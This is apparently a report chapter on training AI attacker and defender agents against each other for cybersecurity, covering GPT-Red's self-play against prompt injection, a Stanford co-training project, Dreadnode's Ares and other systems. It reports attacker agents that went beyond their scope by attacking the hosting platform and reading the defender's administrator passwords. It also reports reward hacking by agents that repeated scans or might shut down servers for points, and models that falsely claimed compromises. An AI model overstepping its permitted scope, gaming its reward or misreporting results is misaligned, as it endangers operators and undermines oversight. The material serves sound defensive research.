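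On CAGE 4, such a test would also need several training runs for each method. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's training code and retrained it from three random starting points. The resulting defenders' average scores ranged from −317 to −190, so a 100-point gap between one co-trained defender and one ordinary defender could easily be luck.

### Self-play against prompt injection

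The largest published experiment with attackers that learn tested defenses for language models rather than networks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model and several defending models simultaneously. The attacker scored if a valid attack worked, and a defender scored if it resisted and finished its original task. In a smaller controlled experiment, the researchers trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could refine its attacks by querying the defender, and an attacker that kept learning. Training against the learning attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests, and did so fastest. The researchers also checked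 for forgetting and found that later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, but adding defenders made its attacks more varied. OpenAI then used the finished attacker's prompts to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of a public injection challenge, that attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 in less than 4% of attempts.

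This is good evidence that training against attackers that learn can make a defender more robust. Resistance to injection would also help a blue agent, which has to read logs and files that an intruder may have written. But the evidence doesn't show that the same training would protect a network. A model facing an injection can safely ignore the planted instruction and carry on with its task. A network defender often can't see the attack at all, and its repairs may interrupt the services it's supposed to protect.

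In most of OpenAI's tests, the attacker could change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and each attempt ended with a result that could be scored. But an intruder who gets past a network defender once may keep that access for days and use it to reach other machines.

OpenAI could also let its attacker write almost any text, because the defending model reads text in real use too. In CAGE 4, by contrast, the attacker chooses from nine abstract actions. Co-training can prepare a defender for new combinations of those nine, but a real intruder isn't limited to them. To train on a wider range of attacks, both agents need real machines, where each game takes much longer.

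## Training two language-model agents on working machines

In 2026, two students at Stanford University trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other on a network of real services. The project is small, but it is the clearest published example of co-training in which both agents write commands for working machines instead of choosing abstract actions from a list.

### Why real machines make training harder

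A defender in CAGE 2 has 145 possible actions. A language model at a command line writes text in short pieces called tokens, so its choices are practically unlimited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token commands is

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

Nearly all the strings a language-model agent could enter as commands are nonsense, and some of the rest would break the machine. The agent has to learn to write commands that run before it can learn which ones help.

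Each attempt is also slow. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform for training network defenders and reports that one attack or repair can take several minutes on a virtual copy of a network, compared with milliseconds in a simulation. Running 10,000 actions takes about two weeks at two minutes each and ten seconds at one millisecond each. *NetForge RL* (2026) describes a simulator whose simplified core runs 250,000 steps per second. At that speed, the 2 million training steps that Nyberg and colleagues used would take eight seconds.

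Real infrastructure also breaks. On a commercial practice network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues lost eight of ten runs with one model to dropped connections and tools that hung. Researchers can discard such runs in an evaluation, but a training program that records a dropped connection as a failed attack teaches the agent to avoid actions that may have been good. In long runs, the session history filled the model's context window after about eight hours, so the harness shortened the history. The attacker then lost passwords it had found and scanned the same machines again.

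Scoring is also harder, because a program has to inspect the machines to check whether a service still responds, a flaw is still open or a secret has leaked. If a check is wrong, the agent learns from an incorrect score.

Most researchers therefore avoid training on real machines. Hammar's method is to run attacks on a virtual copy of the target network, use the measurements to build a simulator, train the defender there and test it on the copy. If the defender does badly, the researcher collects more data and repeats the process. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo et al., 2026) trains agents on synthetic records of attempts, without running any machines, and reports gains of up to 13.1 percentage points on capture-the-flag tests. But unlike an opponent, a fixed set of records can't react when the agent tries something new.

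### Four hosts and one model on both sides

The Stanford range ran in software containers on a single cloud machine. Its four targets were a web server, a name server, a file server and a database. The attacker and the defender each had a separate control container. Every target had at least one way in and a way to get from an ordinary account to root access. The students made these weaknesses overlap so that fixing one didn't shut the attacker out, because an attacker that never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from.

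Both agents used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model with 9 billion parameters. To make the choice of command manageable, the students split it in two. A smaller policy picked a host and a type of tool, and the language model then wrote the command:

P(action) = P(host, tool) × P(command | host, tool)

PPO trained both parts. Each step went as follows:

1. A program inspected the range and told the agents which services were running and what their earlier commands had returned.
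2. Each agent chose a host and a tool, then wrote a command.
3. A filter blocked destructive or out-of-scope commands, and the range ran the others.
4. The program inspected the range again and calculated a score for each side.

The two agents learned simultaneously.

The split often interrupted attacks, because the smaller policy chose again at every step and switched to another host partway through. An intrusion usually requires several steps in a row on the same machine.

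The filter in step 3 addresses a problem that has already occurred. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attackers couldn't reach their targets, some attacked the platform hosting the range and the defender's own machine. One read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, on a computer the two agents shared. The researchers then added limits to the attacker's prompt and gave the agents separate machines. In training, a successful shortcut of this kind would have earned a reward, making the attacker more likely to repeat it.

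### Scoring one network from both sides

The attacker's main reward came from a ladder of five rungs:

| Furthest point reached | Value |
|---|---:|
| Scanning only | 0 |
| Stolen login credentials | 0.5 |
| Running code on a target | 1.5 |
| User flag, readable from an ordinary account | 3.5 |
| Root flag, readable only with full control | 8.0 |

The attacker received a reward only when it reached a higher stage of the attack than before. Going from stolen credentials, worth 0.5, to a user flag, worth 3.5, earned it 3.0, and stealing more credentials afterwards earned nothing. A flag counted only if the real secret appeared in the attacker's output, because otherwise the model could have been rewarded for printing something that looked like a flag.

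The defender lost whatever the attacker gained. It earned 0.4 to 0.5 for each of eight kinds of flaw it closed, and each required service that went offline gave the attacker 0.4. Suppose the attacker has captured a user flag, the defender has closed two kinds of flaw, and one service is down:

| State of the range | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---:|---:|
| User flag captured | +3.5 | −3.5 |
| Two kinds of flaw closed, worth 0.5 and 0.4 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
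| One required service offline | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | +3.0 | −3.0 |

The full score also included small terms for the quality of each command and for a language model's estimate of how promising the situation looked.

The penalty for an outage looks too low. At least four of the eight kinds of flaw were on the web server. If the scoring program treats a flaw as closed when its service stops answering, a defender could shut down the web server, lose 0.4 and gain at least 1.6. Neither of the two episodes the students published in detail shows this, but agents tend to find such loopholes with longer training. A cap on the total penalty would be worse, since a defender that reached it could disconnect every remaining machine without further penalty.

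Chat models have the same problem, because a model that refuses every request can't be tricked into answering a harmful one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training an attacking and a defending chat model together, with harmless requests mixed in that the defender has to answer well. On a network, the equivalent would be simulated users like those in CAGE 4, but the Stanford range instead checked whether services were up.

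### What improved, and for which side

The students compared the trained pair with the same model on both sides and no training:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Episodes in which the attacker stole credentials | 5% | 71% |
| Episodes in which it ran code on a target | 5% | 21% |
| Episodes in which it captured a user flag | 2% | 21% |
| Episodes in which it captured a root flag | 0% | 3% |
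| Attacker's commands that were valid and ran cleanly | 53% | 55% |
| Defender's commands that were valid and ran cleanly | 51% | 76% |

The attacker clearly got better at attacking. The defender's only measured improvement was in writing commands that work, which doesn't show that it got better at defending. The two can change separately, as the attacker's thefts increased fourteenfold while its command reliability barely changed. It had begun to attempt more difficult steps, which often failed.

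In one published episode, the defender issued valid commands that had little effect. In 13 steps, it sent nine commands to delete scripts from the web server. Only two named scripts on the project's list of flaws, and two others repeated earlier deletions. The delete command it used reports success even when the file doesn't exist. Meanwhile, the attacker took credentials from the database and used them to log in to the web server, where it captured the user flag.

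Over the whole run, the defender tried many kinds of sensible repair, including changing the database password and locking down scripts that gave root access. Within a single episode, though, it tended to repeat the repair that worked most reliably, and it used no more kinds of repair than the untrained model did.

The rise in thefts doesn't prove that the defender got worse, because it faced a much stronger attacker. To tell whether it did, the students would have needed to test the trained defender against the untrained attacker, and the untrained defender against the trained attacker. If the trained attacker stole credentials in 95% of episodes against the untrained defender, for example, the 71% against the trained defender would be a real improvement. If the rate was 71% against both, training would have added no protection.

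The sample is also small. The percentages come from the training run itself, which had about 16 updates. The 3% is a single root flag, so the trained pair played only 29 to 40 episodes. If they played 34, the 21% for user flags is seven episodes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 37%. The attacker captured its root flag at the fourth update and never captured another, so it hadn't learned to capture root flags reliably.

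The jump from 5% to 71% is too large to be due to chance within this run. But another run might turn out quite differently, and both agents trained and played on the same four machines, so the result doesn't show how they would do on a new network. The students present it as evidence that this training can improve a small model, not as an estimate of how well the method usually works. That claim is reasonable for the attacker. For the defender, the project shows that the training loop runs and that the model's commands become more reliable.

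Training an attacker alone on real machines has gone much further. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to get from an ordinary account to root access on a single Linux machine. The model first learned to imitate 2,000 successful attempts by a larger model, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. It then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 80 attempts per batch. On 12 scenarios kept out of training, with ten attempts at each, its success rate rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after imitation and to 93.3% after reinforcement learning.

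Normann and colleagues' agent had no opponent, and every attempt started in a fresh container with a new secret to find. Those conditions make it easy to run and grade thousands of attempts. Even so, the skill didn't carry over well to unfamiliar weaknesses. The agent succeeded in two of ten attempts on the one type that the researchers had deliberately left out of training.

### Rewards that taught the wrong thing

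*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The Stanford students ran into it repeatedly.

An early version of their reward gave the attacker points when the inspection program found flaws still open, so the attacker could earn points without attacking anything. Another version gave a larger bonus for valid commands, and the attacker learned to scan the same machines repeatedly, since a scan almost always runs cleanly. The students cut the bonus and added a penalty for repeated scanning. In the final version, a valid command that ran cleanly earned about 0.025 points, so 140 of them equaled one user flag.

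A one-time bonus for stealing credentials caused a different failure. The attacker collected the bonus and stopped trying to get further. It went on to use the credentials only after the students removed this bonus, and it eventually captured a root flag. The final ladder still gives 0.5 for stolen credentials, but an attacker that stops there misses another 7.5.

Removing all intermediate rewards didn't work either. When nearly every reward was negative, the models began to produce broken commands and text unrelated to the task. The students had to keep a reward for valid commands that was large enough to prevent this but too small to be worth collecting for its own sake.

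Average reward can be a misleading measure of the attacker's progress. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the attacker's reward rose steadily during training even though it did little more than test connections. With the 9-billion-parameter model, the trained attacker captured more flags than the untrained one but had a lower average reward, because ambitious attempts often failed and lost points. The students therefore judged progress by the highest rung the attacker reached.

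Normann and colleagues found a subtler case when they gave agents a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. The agents' success rate on practice machines kept out of training peaked at 90%, then fell to 75% by the end, while their success rate on the training machines stayed high. Without the bonus, the rate on the held-out machines fell only from 88% to 83%. The bonus had taught the agents to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work, which saves time on known machines but wastes it on new ones. The reward the researchers chose gave 1 point for root access, deducted 1 for failure, and added at most 0.1 for a lower running cost. A slow success therefore always scored higher than a quick failure.

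A defender could pick up the same habit. If its reward favours speed, it may learn to apply a standard set of repairs immediately, whatever the logs contain. The Stanford defender's repeated deletions look a little like this, although its reward had no bonus for speed.

### Defenders that compete but don't learn

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues from April 2026, is the larger experiment with language-model attackers and defenders on real services. The researchers varied where they put the defenders and which model ran them, but they didn't train either side.

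They tried three arrangements: one defender on a single important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender with administrator access to all of them. These are the results for a 30-machine network with Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides and a one-hour limit:

| Defenders | Flags captured, out of 30 | Cost of defence |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20 | – |
| One, on a web server | 18 | $2.10 |
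| One, on a database server | 20 | $2.30 |
| One, on an employee's machine | 21 | $1.85 |
| Thirty, one on each machine | 0 | $63 |
| One, with access to every machine | 0 | $1.31 |

A single defender on one machine made almost no difference because the attacker had nine equivalent machines to choose from. The paper credits the defender on the database server with preventing 33% of the captures, but that figure is the share of flags the attacker missed, which was the same with no defender.

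Like the central defender, the thirty separate defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable. Rewarding them only for preventing captures would teach them to do this every time. They came up with this defence without training, which suggests that a co-trained defender would find it quickly.

The paper's summary says that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out the single-machine defenders, against which the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. It also leaves out the smaller model, which failed on the company network. The 55% comes from Opus's defence of that network, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11.

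That defence failed because the defender changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The monitoring system had recorded the commands that set the new passwords, so the attacker logged in to it and read one of those passwords. A reward for each password changed would still have scored the defence as a success.

On the military network, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The researchers had told the attackers to work quietly, but they scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that they set off thousands of alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a real intruder. A blue agent trained against such noisy attackers may also learn to recognise only noisy attacks.

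### Few other defenders have trained against a live attacker

Very little other work published in 2026 updates a defending language model's weights while an AI attacker is active on the same real machines, though several projects do part of this.

Some researchers train the defender on a fixed set of records, so the training examples stay the same however well it does. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) trains a model on about 68,000 past incidents and the responses to them. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts from logs what the attacker is doing and revises its prediction when events don't match. On published incident logs, it recovered networks up to 23% faster than leading general models. *Minerva* (2026) uses verifiable rewards to train a model on written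 threat reports. A program checks the model's answer, such as an ATT&CK technique, against a stored label.

Other projects also run live contests between attackers and defenders, but they don't train both agents to attack and defend working machines. *Trident* trained only the attacker, and in simulation. In *RvB* (2026), red and blue agents take turns finding and repairing weaknesses, which improves the defended system but does not change the agents. NVIDIA describes a fine-tuned defensive model in a loop with an attacking agent, but the model writes detection rules. Wallace and colleagues trained attackers and defenders together on a far larger scale, but for prompt injection.

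*Kube Sec Gym*, a hobby-scale project, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a live cluster of servers, but for only eight episodes. The model looked for planted configuration mistakes and did not face an attacker.

Computing costs don't fully explain why there is so little work of this kind. Normann and colleagues estimate that training their final attacker cost about $121, but each attempt needed only one machine and a secret file. To train a defender in the same way, researchers also need an attacker that succeeds often enough to be worth stopping, realistic users who notice outages, and a way to reset the whole network after every game. They also need a score that distinguishes a repaired server from one that has merely stopped responding.

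## Grading the defender by what the attacker did

A red agent can keep a complete record of its attack, so the correct answers to an investigation can be known before the blue agent starts investigating. In *Catch Me If You Can*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, Grace and Wendiggensen (2026) presented a system that automatically turns this record into a marking scheme. Defence is usually slow to grade because an analyst has to judge each investigation, and the system removes that step.

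Both speakers work for Dreadnode, the security company that built the system. Grace previously spent four years building and running a purple team at Meta, where each exercise took weeks of engineers' time and testing stopped when the exercise ended. Dreadnode has open-sourced the agents, called Ares, and the practice network, called DreadGOAD. On 3 November 2026 the security vendor CrowdStrike said it would acquire Dreadnode, as Otto (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*.

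### The range and the two teams

Dreadnode's *DreadGOAD* imitates a company network that runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, computers and permissions. It is a heavily modified version of GOAD, a free practice lab. A penetration tester at Orange Cyberdefense created the original, partly to prepare new colleagues for their work, according to Help Net Security's *GOAD*.

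The full lab has five virtual machines and more than 50 deliberate flaws. The machines belong to three domains, which are groups of accounts and computers under common administration. The domains belong to two larger groups called forests. Public walkthroughs explain how to break into GOAD, and a language model's training data may include them. DreadGOAD can therefore generate copies with new passwords and new names for the domains, machines and people, while keeping every attack path the same.

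Dreadnode's *Ares* supplies the two teams. The red team's orchestrating agent directs seven specialists with jobs such as scanning the network, stealing credentials and moving between machines. Dreadnode first tried general-purpose agents with more than a hundred tools each, but they forgot what they had tried and repeated work. The specialists can consistently take over most of the lab, by different routes.

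The blue side has an orchestrator and four specialists, which assess alerts, hunt for further evidence, trace the attacker's movement between machines and decide what to escalate. They can read Windows event logs, system metrics and alerts, within limits on time, text and the number of queries. They work out what happened and suggest repairs but can't carry them out, so nothing they do affects the attack.

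### How an attack becomes a marking scheme

One round works like this:

1. Red attacks the range. Its orchestrator chooses each step from what earlier steps uncovered, so nobody writes the route in advance.
2. Programs with fixed rules read the raw output of red's tools and enter each confirmed discovery, such as a working password, in a shared record.
3. The Windows machines send their logs to a database that blue can query. Blue has no access to red's record.
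4. When red finishes, software combines the record with the final state of the network to produce the marking scheme.
5. Blue's findings receive a score based on that scheme.

When the defender is graded by what the attacker did, it gets credit for uncovering the attacker's route and loses marks for missing it, even if nobody expected that route. A checklist written beforehand wouldn't work, because it could leave that route out.

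The second step guards against false claims, since a language model may output that it controls a domain when it doesn't. Ares ignores the claim unless a tool's output confirms it. Otherwise, blue would lose marks for failing to find a compromise that never happened.

Ares also checks blue's claims, though less strictly. It compares the indicators that blue extracts with recent log data, and cuts the confidence score of any evidence it can't confirm by 15%. According to SANS Institute's *SEC536*, some entrants in a contest for AI forensic investigators went further, with software that wouldn't record any finding the agent couldn't link to a real piece of evidence. The judges had to invent their own way of checking the entries because no standard for grading such investigations existed.

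Red's record can still be wrong or incomplete. If a program in step 2 fails to recognise a successful attack, blue may report it correctly and get no credit. Operators can also add passwords or machines to the record by hand to help a stuck attack continue. Red never discovered those, so the marking scheme would have to exclude them.

A complete record of red's actions causes a different problem, because some of those actions leave no trace in the logs. When red copies an encrypted credential and cracks it on its own computer, the network's logs don't record the cracking. A defender could find everything in the logs and still score below 100%. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark by grading agents only on actions that the available logs could reveal.

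### What the score counts

The score has three parts. The first, identification, measures whether blue found the right indicators (such as the accounts and addresses the attacker used) and named the right ATT&CK techniques.

The second part, evidence quality, depends on how complete the evidence is, how well each finding matches actual events, and how high blue's reasoning reaches on the "pyramid of pain", Bianco's ranking of evidence by how hard it is for an attacker to change. As MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains, the hash of a malicious file, a kind of fingerprint, identifies that exact file but stops matching if the attacker changes a single byte. The attacker's techniques are at the top of the pyramid because they are the hardest to change.

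The third part, completeness, is mostly about the timeline. Blue has to put the first break-in, the gain in privileges and the movement between machines in the right order.

Suppose red steals an employee's password, uses it to enter a file server and finds an administrator's password there. A report that names both accounts but misses the server has two of the three main facts. It would score fairly well on identification, but its timeline would have a gap where a repair team needs to look.

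A defender's detection rate depends heavily on what counts as a detection, as an attack that Grace and Wendiggensen replayed in their talk shows. Red carried out 175 actions in 34 minutes and took over all three domains. Blue produced 47 detections, which the system counted as detecting 91% of red's actions, or about 159. Each detection must therefore have covered more than three actions on average.

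The details are less impressive than the 91%. Red obtained four credentials, three of them by reading passwords left in accessible places. Blue noticed activity connected with two of these three but classified it as ordinary file access and the start of a service. It recognised only the fourth theft, so an analyst who read only blue's conclusions would have learned of one stolen credential out of four.

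Technique coverage has a similar weakness. An attacker can usually carry out one technique in several ways, and recognising one is little evidence that the defender can recognise the others. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid 2026* (2026) therefore counts these distinct ways, which it calls "implementations", and separately rates how good the available signals are. If a technique has five implementations and blue recognises the only one red used, blue gets full credit for the technique in that attack, even though it may be unable to recognise the other four.

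### Playing the same attack again

A language model chooses red's steps, so red rarely takes the same route twice. This gives blue varied practice but makes its progress hard to measure. If blue scores 60% before a change and 70% after it, the change may have helped, or the second attack may have been easier.

Ares solves this by saving the logs, red's record and the state of the network at the end of each attack. To replay the attack, it starts a stand-in for the original network and feeds the recorded logs into the same databases at their original pace. To blue, this looks exactly like a live attack. The marking scheme is also the same, so only the defender differs between the two tests. Replays also cost much less because nobody has to run the whole network again.

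The logs' original pace matters because blue investigates during the attack. If they all arrived at once, an agent that took an hour to reach its first conclusion could do as well as one that kept up.

Replay doesn't remove all the randomness, because blue also runs on language models and may investigate the same logs differently each time. A difference of a few points between two versions of blue doesn't mean much until each has been run several times on each attack.

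Replay also works only because blue can't intervene. Suppose blue could disable accounts and disabled the stolen one ten minutes into a recorded attack. The logs for minute eleven would still show the attacker using that account, because the machines produced them months earlier. Recorded logs can test an investigator or a detection rule, but to test a defender that blocks attacks, someone has to run the attack again on a network the defender can change.

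### How the first blue team failed

The first version of blue failed almost immediately because two or three broad searches of the Windows logs could return 200,000 tokens, enough to fill the model's context window before it had assembled any evidence.

Once Dreadnode had dealt with that, blue turned out to be too slow. A leading model could take two to three minutes to return an answer, and by then the attack had moved on. In the replayed attack from the talk, red took full control of its first domain in less than seven minutes, enough time for a model that slow to return only two or three answers.

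Blue also stopped too early. It would find one compromised account, treat the case as solved and never investigate what the attacker had done next. The mistake is understandable for a language model, since a report on one compromised account looks finished. Including the timeline in the score is useful here because an agent that stops at the first finding can't put the later events in order.

### Six cycles of improvement

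Dreadnode then let the blue team improve itself. After each set of attacks, blue received its scores, worked backwards to where it had gone wrong, and rewrote its own prompts and the code of its tools. The weights of the underlying models stayed the same, so this was a revision of the harness and not training in the strict sense. Dreadnode kept some attacks out of the process and used them only for testing. Grace and Wendiggensen reported these results after six cycles:

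| Measure | Held-out attacks, before | Held-out attacks, after | Gain in points | Training attacks, before | Training attacks, after | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Timeline accuracy | 20% | 68% | 48 | 17% | 72% | 55 |
| Technique coverage | 25% | 62% | 37 | 42% | 58% | 16 |
| Indicators found | 45% | 65% | 20 | 65% | 73% | 8 |
| Overall score | 54% | 72% | 18 | 55% | 75% | 20 |

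The timeline score improved most. Grace and Wendiggensen credit a single change to the prompts, which made blue, on every call, ask a reasoning model where the attacker would probably go next. Being a few minutes behind then mattered less, because blue was already looking in likely places. The explanation is plausible, and replay makes it easy to test by removing the instruction, running the same attacks again and measuring how far the timeline score falls.

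Blue's largest code changes reduced the amount of text it had to read. It rewrote the program that extracts information from Windows logs eight times, each time forming a hypothesis about what it needed and comparing scores in the next cycle. It also made its query engine faster so it could search during the attack.

The same process cut the average cost of an investigation by about a quarter, from $2.13 to roughly $1.60. By this point Blue tended to keep searching long after there was nothing left to find, so it gave itself a clearer definition of when an investigation was finished. It also stopped fetching evidence it already had.

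The results on held-out attacks are the best evidence that blue learned something general. If it had only memorised the training attacks, its held-out scores would have barely changed, but its overall score rose almost as much on the held-out attacks as on the training attacks. Technique coverage ended slightly higher on the held-out attacks (62%) than on the training attacks (58%), after starting 17 points lower. The two sets probably differed in difficulty, so the small gaps between them don't mean much.

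The overall score must include something besides the other three measures, because it reached 72% on held-out attacks, higher than all three, and an average can't be higher than everything in it. The missing component is presumably evidence quality, which seems to have improved the least. The three listed measures rose by between 20 and 48 points on those attacks, but the overall score rose by only 18. If the overall score is an average with fixed weights, evidence quality must have risen by less than 18 points, and it may have fallen. Blue clearly became better at reconstructing the order of events, but it is less clear that it became better at supporting its conclusions.

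### How new the held-out attacks were

Grace and Wendiggensen say the held-out attacks looked substantially different from the training attacks. But both sets took place on the same range, with the same flaws and the same kinds of logs. Testing on a renamed copy of the lab would make little difference, because the copy keeps every attack path. New names stop a model from reciting a walkthrough, but a defender that has learned which logs reveal a certain flaw can use that knowledge on every copy.

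Dreadnode also gives blue ready-made log queries for several of the techniques that DreadGOAD's flaws allow, such as credential theft and certificate abuse. This is reasonable, since real defenders have such queries too. But a held-out attack can therefore take an unfamiliar route and still use only techniques that blue's designers had prepared for.

The same caution applies to Dreadnode's estimate that the lab can produce about 240,000 different attacks. The number comes from multiplying four factors:

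300 × 20 × 5 × 8 = 240,000

There are about 300 routes through the lab. Pushing red away from its preferred choices gives 20 versions of each route, adding failed attacks multiplies the total by 5, and letting the attack branch out multiplies it by 8. The failed attacks are valuable because many real intruders get a foothold and go no further, and a defender trained only on successful attacks might misjudge them.

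Multiplying gives the right total only if every combination is possible and different from the others. If only 10 of the 20 versions, 3 of the 5 and 4 of the 8 left noticeably different logs, the total would be 36,000. Each new route also adds 800 attacks to the count (20 × 5 × 8), although the defender may have only one new thing to learn from them.

The figure is for attacks the lab could generate, not attacks anyone has run. If each took 34 minutes and cost $8.41, like the attack in the talk, running them all would occupy one range for more than 15 years and cost about $2 million. Even so, 300 routes would be far more variety than most defenders have trained on, and the main obstacle Dreadnode set out to remove was the shortage of varied, reliably labeled attacks.

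A working company also produces much more varied logs than a five-machine lab. *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer, 2025) describes investigations that can take skilled people weeks and involve hundreds of millions of records from hundreds of types of log. Most of those records concern harmless activity. Dreadnode's four measures don't include a false-alarm rate, and Anand and colleagues found that language models flag a lot of innocent behaviour. A blue agent could score 72% in the lab and still raise too many false alarms for a real security team to use it.

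### Rerunning an attack to test a repair

Researchers have to rerun the attack to grade a defender that changes the network. Frydman and colleagues do this in COHORT, the June 2026 system in which specialised agents propose, write and criticise repairs. The attacker is a script in Caldera, a MITRE tool that carries out real attack steps in a fixed order. The script always gets the same result on the same network.

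Each test starts with the script attacking the unrepaired network. The agents work from a report of that attack. They can use at most 20 device commands per attempt, and the critic can ask for corrections for up to five rounds. The script then attacks the repaired network, and the repair's effectiveness is

E = (share of attack steps that succeeded before) − (share that succeeded after)

If all five steps of an attack succeed before the repair and four succeed afterwards, E is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The repair counts as a success if E is above zero and the compromised machine can still reach another machine on the network and a page on the internet.

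The researchers used four attacks (data theft, ransomware, lateral movement and theft through the system that looks up internet names) on three networks of different sizes. They compared the full team of agents with a single agent, and with a team that never acted on the critic's advice. All of them used the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini. In total they tested 1,782 repairs:

| Result | Single agent | Team, no revisions | Full team |
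|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repairs that hindered the attack and passed both connection checks | 10.7% | 38.6% | 46.7% |
| Repairs that passed both connection checks | 92.0% | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Average cost per attempted repair | $0.09 | $0.22 | $0.47 |
| Cost per successful repair | $0.84 | $0.57 | $1.01 |

The last row divides the cost by the success rate to give the cost of each successful repair. The full team succeeded most often, but the team without revisions produced successful repairs for a little over half the price. The critic's corrections also led to bolder repairs, which broke a connection more often. Still, a security team would probably pay the extra 44 cents for a repair that is more likely to work the first time.

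Rerunning the attack exposed mistakes that a review of the commands had missed. Firewall rules and similar network filters hindered the attack in only 5.8% of 139 attempts, although many followed standard advice. The rules were often in the wrong place or came after one that had already allowed the traffic. The critic could find errors in a command's text, but it couldn't determine whether the attacker's traffic would ever reach the rule. Changes to individual machines, such as tighter permissions, worked in 63.3% of 341 attempts.

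Some of those successes may be narrow. The category with the highest success rate, 82.1% of 39 attempts, restricted which programs particular accounts could run. A script that needs one of those programs fails, but a person or a language model would look for another program that does the same job. Even with their fixed script, Frydman and colleagues found that some repairs failed because they disabled one tool when the attack had an equivalent available. The agent that proposes repairs also reads a report of the attack that will later test them, so it can fit a repair to that attack. The researchers told it not to block specific indicators such as addresses, which limits this but doesn't prevent it.

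The standard for success is low in other ways too. A repair that stops one early step passes even if the attacker still gets the data by another route. The connection checks consist of one signal to a neighbouring machine and one web request, so a repair that broke the company's email or slowed its database could also pass. But each scripted step either succeeds or fails as a whole, so a repair that stops only part of a step gets no credit.

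Combining repairs helped, but nearly all of the gain came from the first four. The researchers kept each successful repair in place, unless it made the total effect worse, and then added the next one. With the full team, the share of attack steps that succeeded fell by about 52 percentage points. Later repairs mostly covered steps that earlier ones had already stopped. The researchers never removed an early repair to make room for a better combination, so the order in which the repairs arrived may partly explain why later ones added little.

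Frydman and colleagues tested each network only against the attack it had been hardened against, and they list testing against a different attack as future work. They also have no results from human experts on the same task, so it is hard to say whether 46.7% is good. An engineer with the same 20 commands might do much better, or might put the firewall rules in the same wrong places.

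## Writing detection rules from an attacking agent's runs

A detection rule runs only on logs, so a recorded attack can test it. In September 2026, NVIDIA and CrowdStrike published results from a system that uses recordings this way. A red agent attacks a practice network, a blue agent writes rules that would have caught the attack, and new attacks test whether the rules still work.

### From an attack to a deployed rule

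NVIDIA supplied a plain-language description of its computing infrastructure, with sensitive details removed. AI agents helped turn the description into an isolated cyber range, and NVIDIA's security experts checked that the range and the attack routes through it were realistic. The machines ran sensors from Falcon, CrowdStrike's security platform, so the blue agent had the kind of telemetry a Falcon customer has.

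Each round has four stages:

1. The red agent receives an objective, chooses a route and attacks. Software records its actions while the sensors record what happens on the machines.
2. The blue agent receives both records, reconstructs the attack and works out which existing rules raised an alert and where the gaps are.
3. It drafts new rules. A series of checks sends faulty drafts back for correction, and the rules that pass go live.
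4. A new attack pursues the same objective. The red agent then learns which rules raised alerts and looks for a way around them.

Unlike the blue team in Dreadnode's Ares, NVIDIA and CrowdStrike's blue agent starts with a record of the red agent's run and has to turn it into a rule that will detect the attack next time. Their results therefore don't show whether the agent could have found the attack by itself.

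NVIDIA intends to run the loop until the red agent cannot find a viable route through the range. As with the double oracle algorithm, the agent may fail to find a route even though one exists.

### Checks on a draft rule

A language model can easily write a rule that looks right but never raises an alert, or one that raises alerts all day. Suppose the red agent broke into a web server called web-03 and used the server's own software to create an administrator account called jsmith2. The blue agent might go through these drafts:

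| Raise an alert when... | Problem | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| the field "creator_risk" is high | The sensors record no such field | Valid fields |
| someone creates the account jsmith2 on web-03 | The next attacker will choose another name | No environment-specific strings |
| someone logs in remotely and creates an administrator account | That isn't how this attack worked, so the rule finds nothing | Replay |
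| someone creates any account | The rule catches the attack, and also every new employee | Independent review |
| web server software starts an unusual program and an administrator account appears soon afterwards | None of the above | – |

In the first check, a program rejects any draft that uses fields or query syntax the sensors don't support, which the blue agent can look up. It also rejects rules tied to a particular address, host, user or subnet, since such details rank low on Bianco's pyramid of pain. The replay runs the draft against the telemetry from the recorded attack. Finally, a model that took no part in the drafting judges whether the rule targets the right behaviour, is robust and makes good use of several signals.

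A detection rule needs more than valid fields and syntax. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on public rules written in Sigma, a common format that software can translate for different log systems. On 188 held-out rules, it scored 8.17 overall, compared with 4.61 before fine-tuning and 7.88 for the best general-purpose model. Several general-purpose models wrote fully valid Sigma with weak detection logic. The scores came from format checks and a judging model, so they don't measure how many attacks the rules would have caught. The prompts also included field names and sample values from the correct rule, which made the task easier than starting from raw logs.

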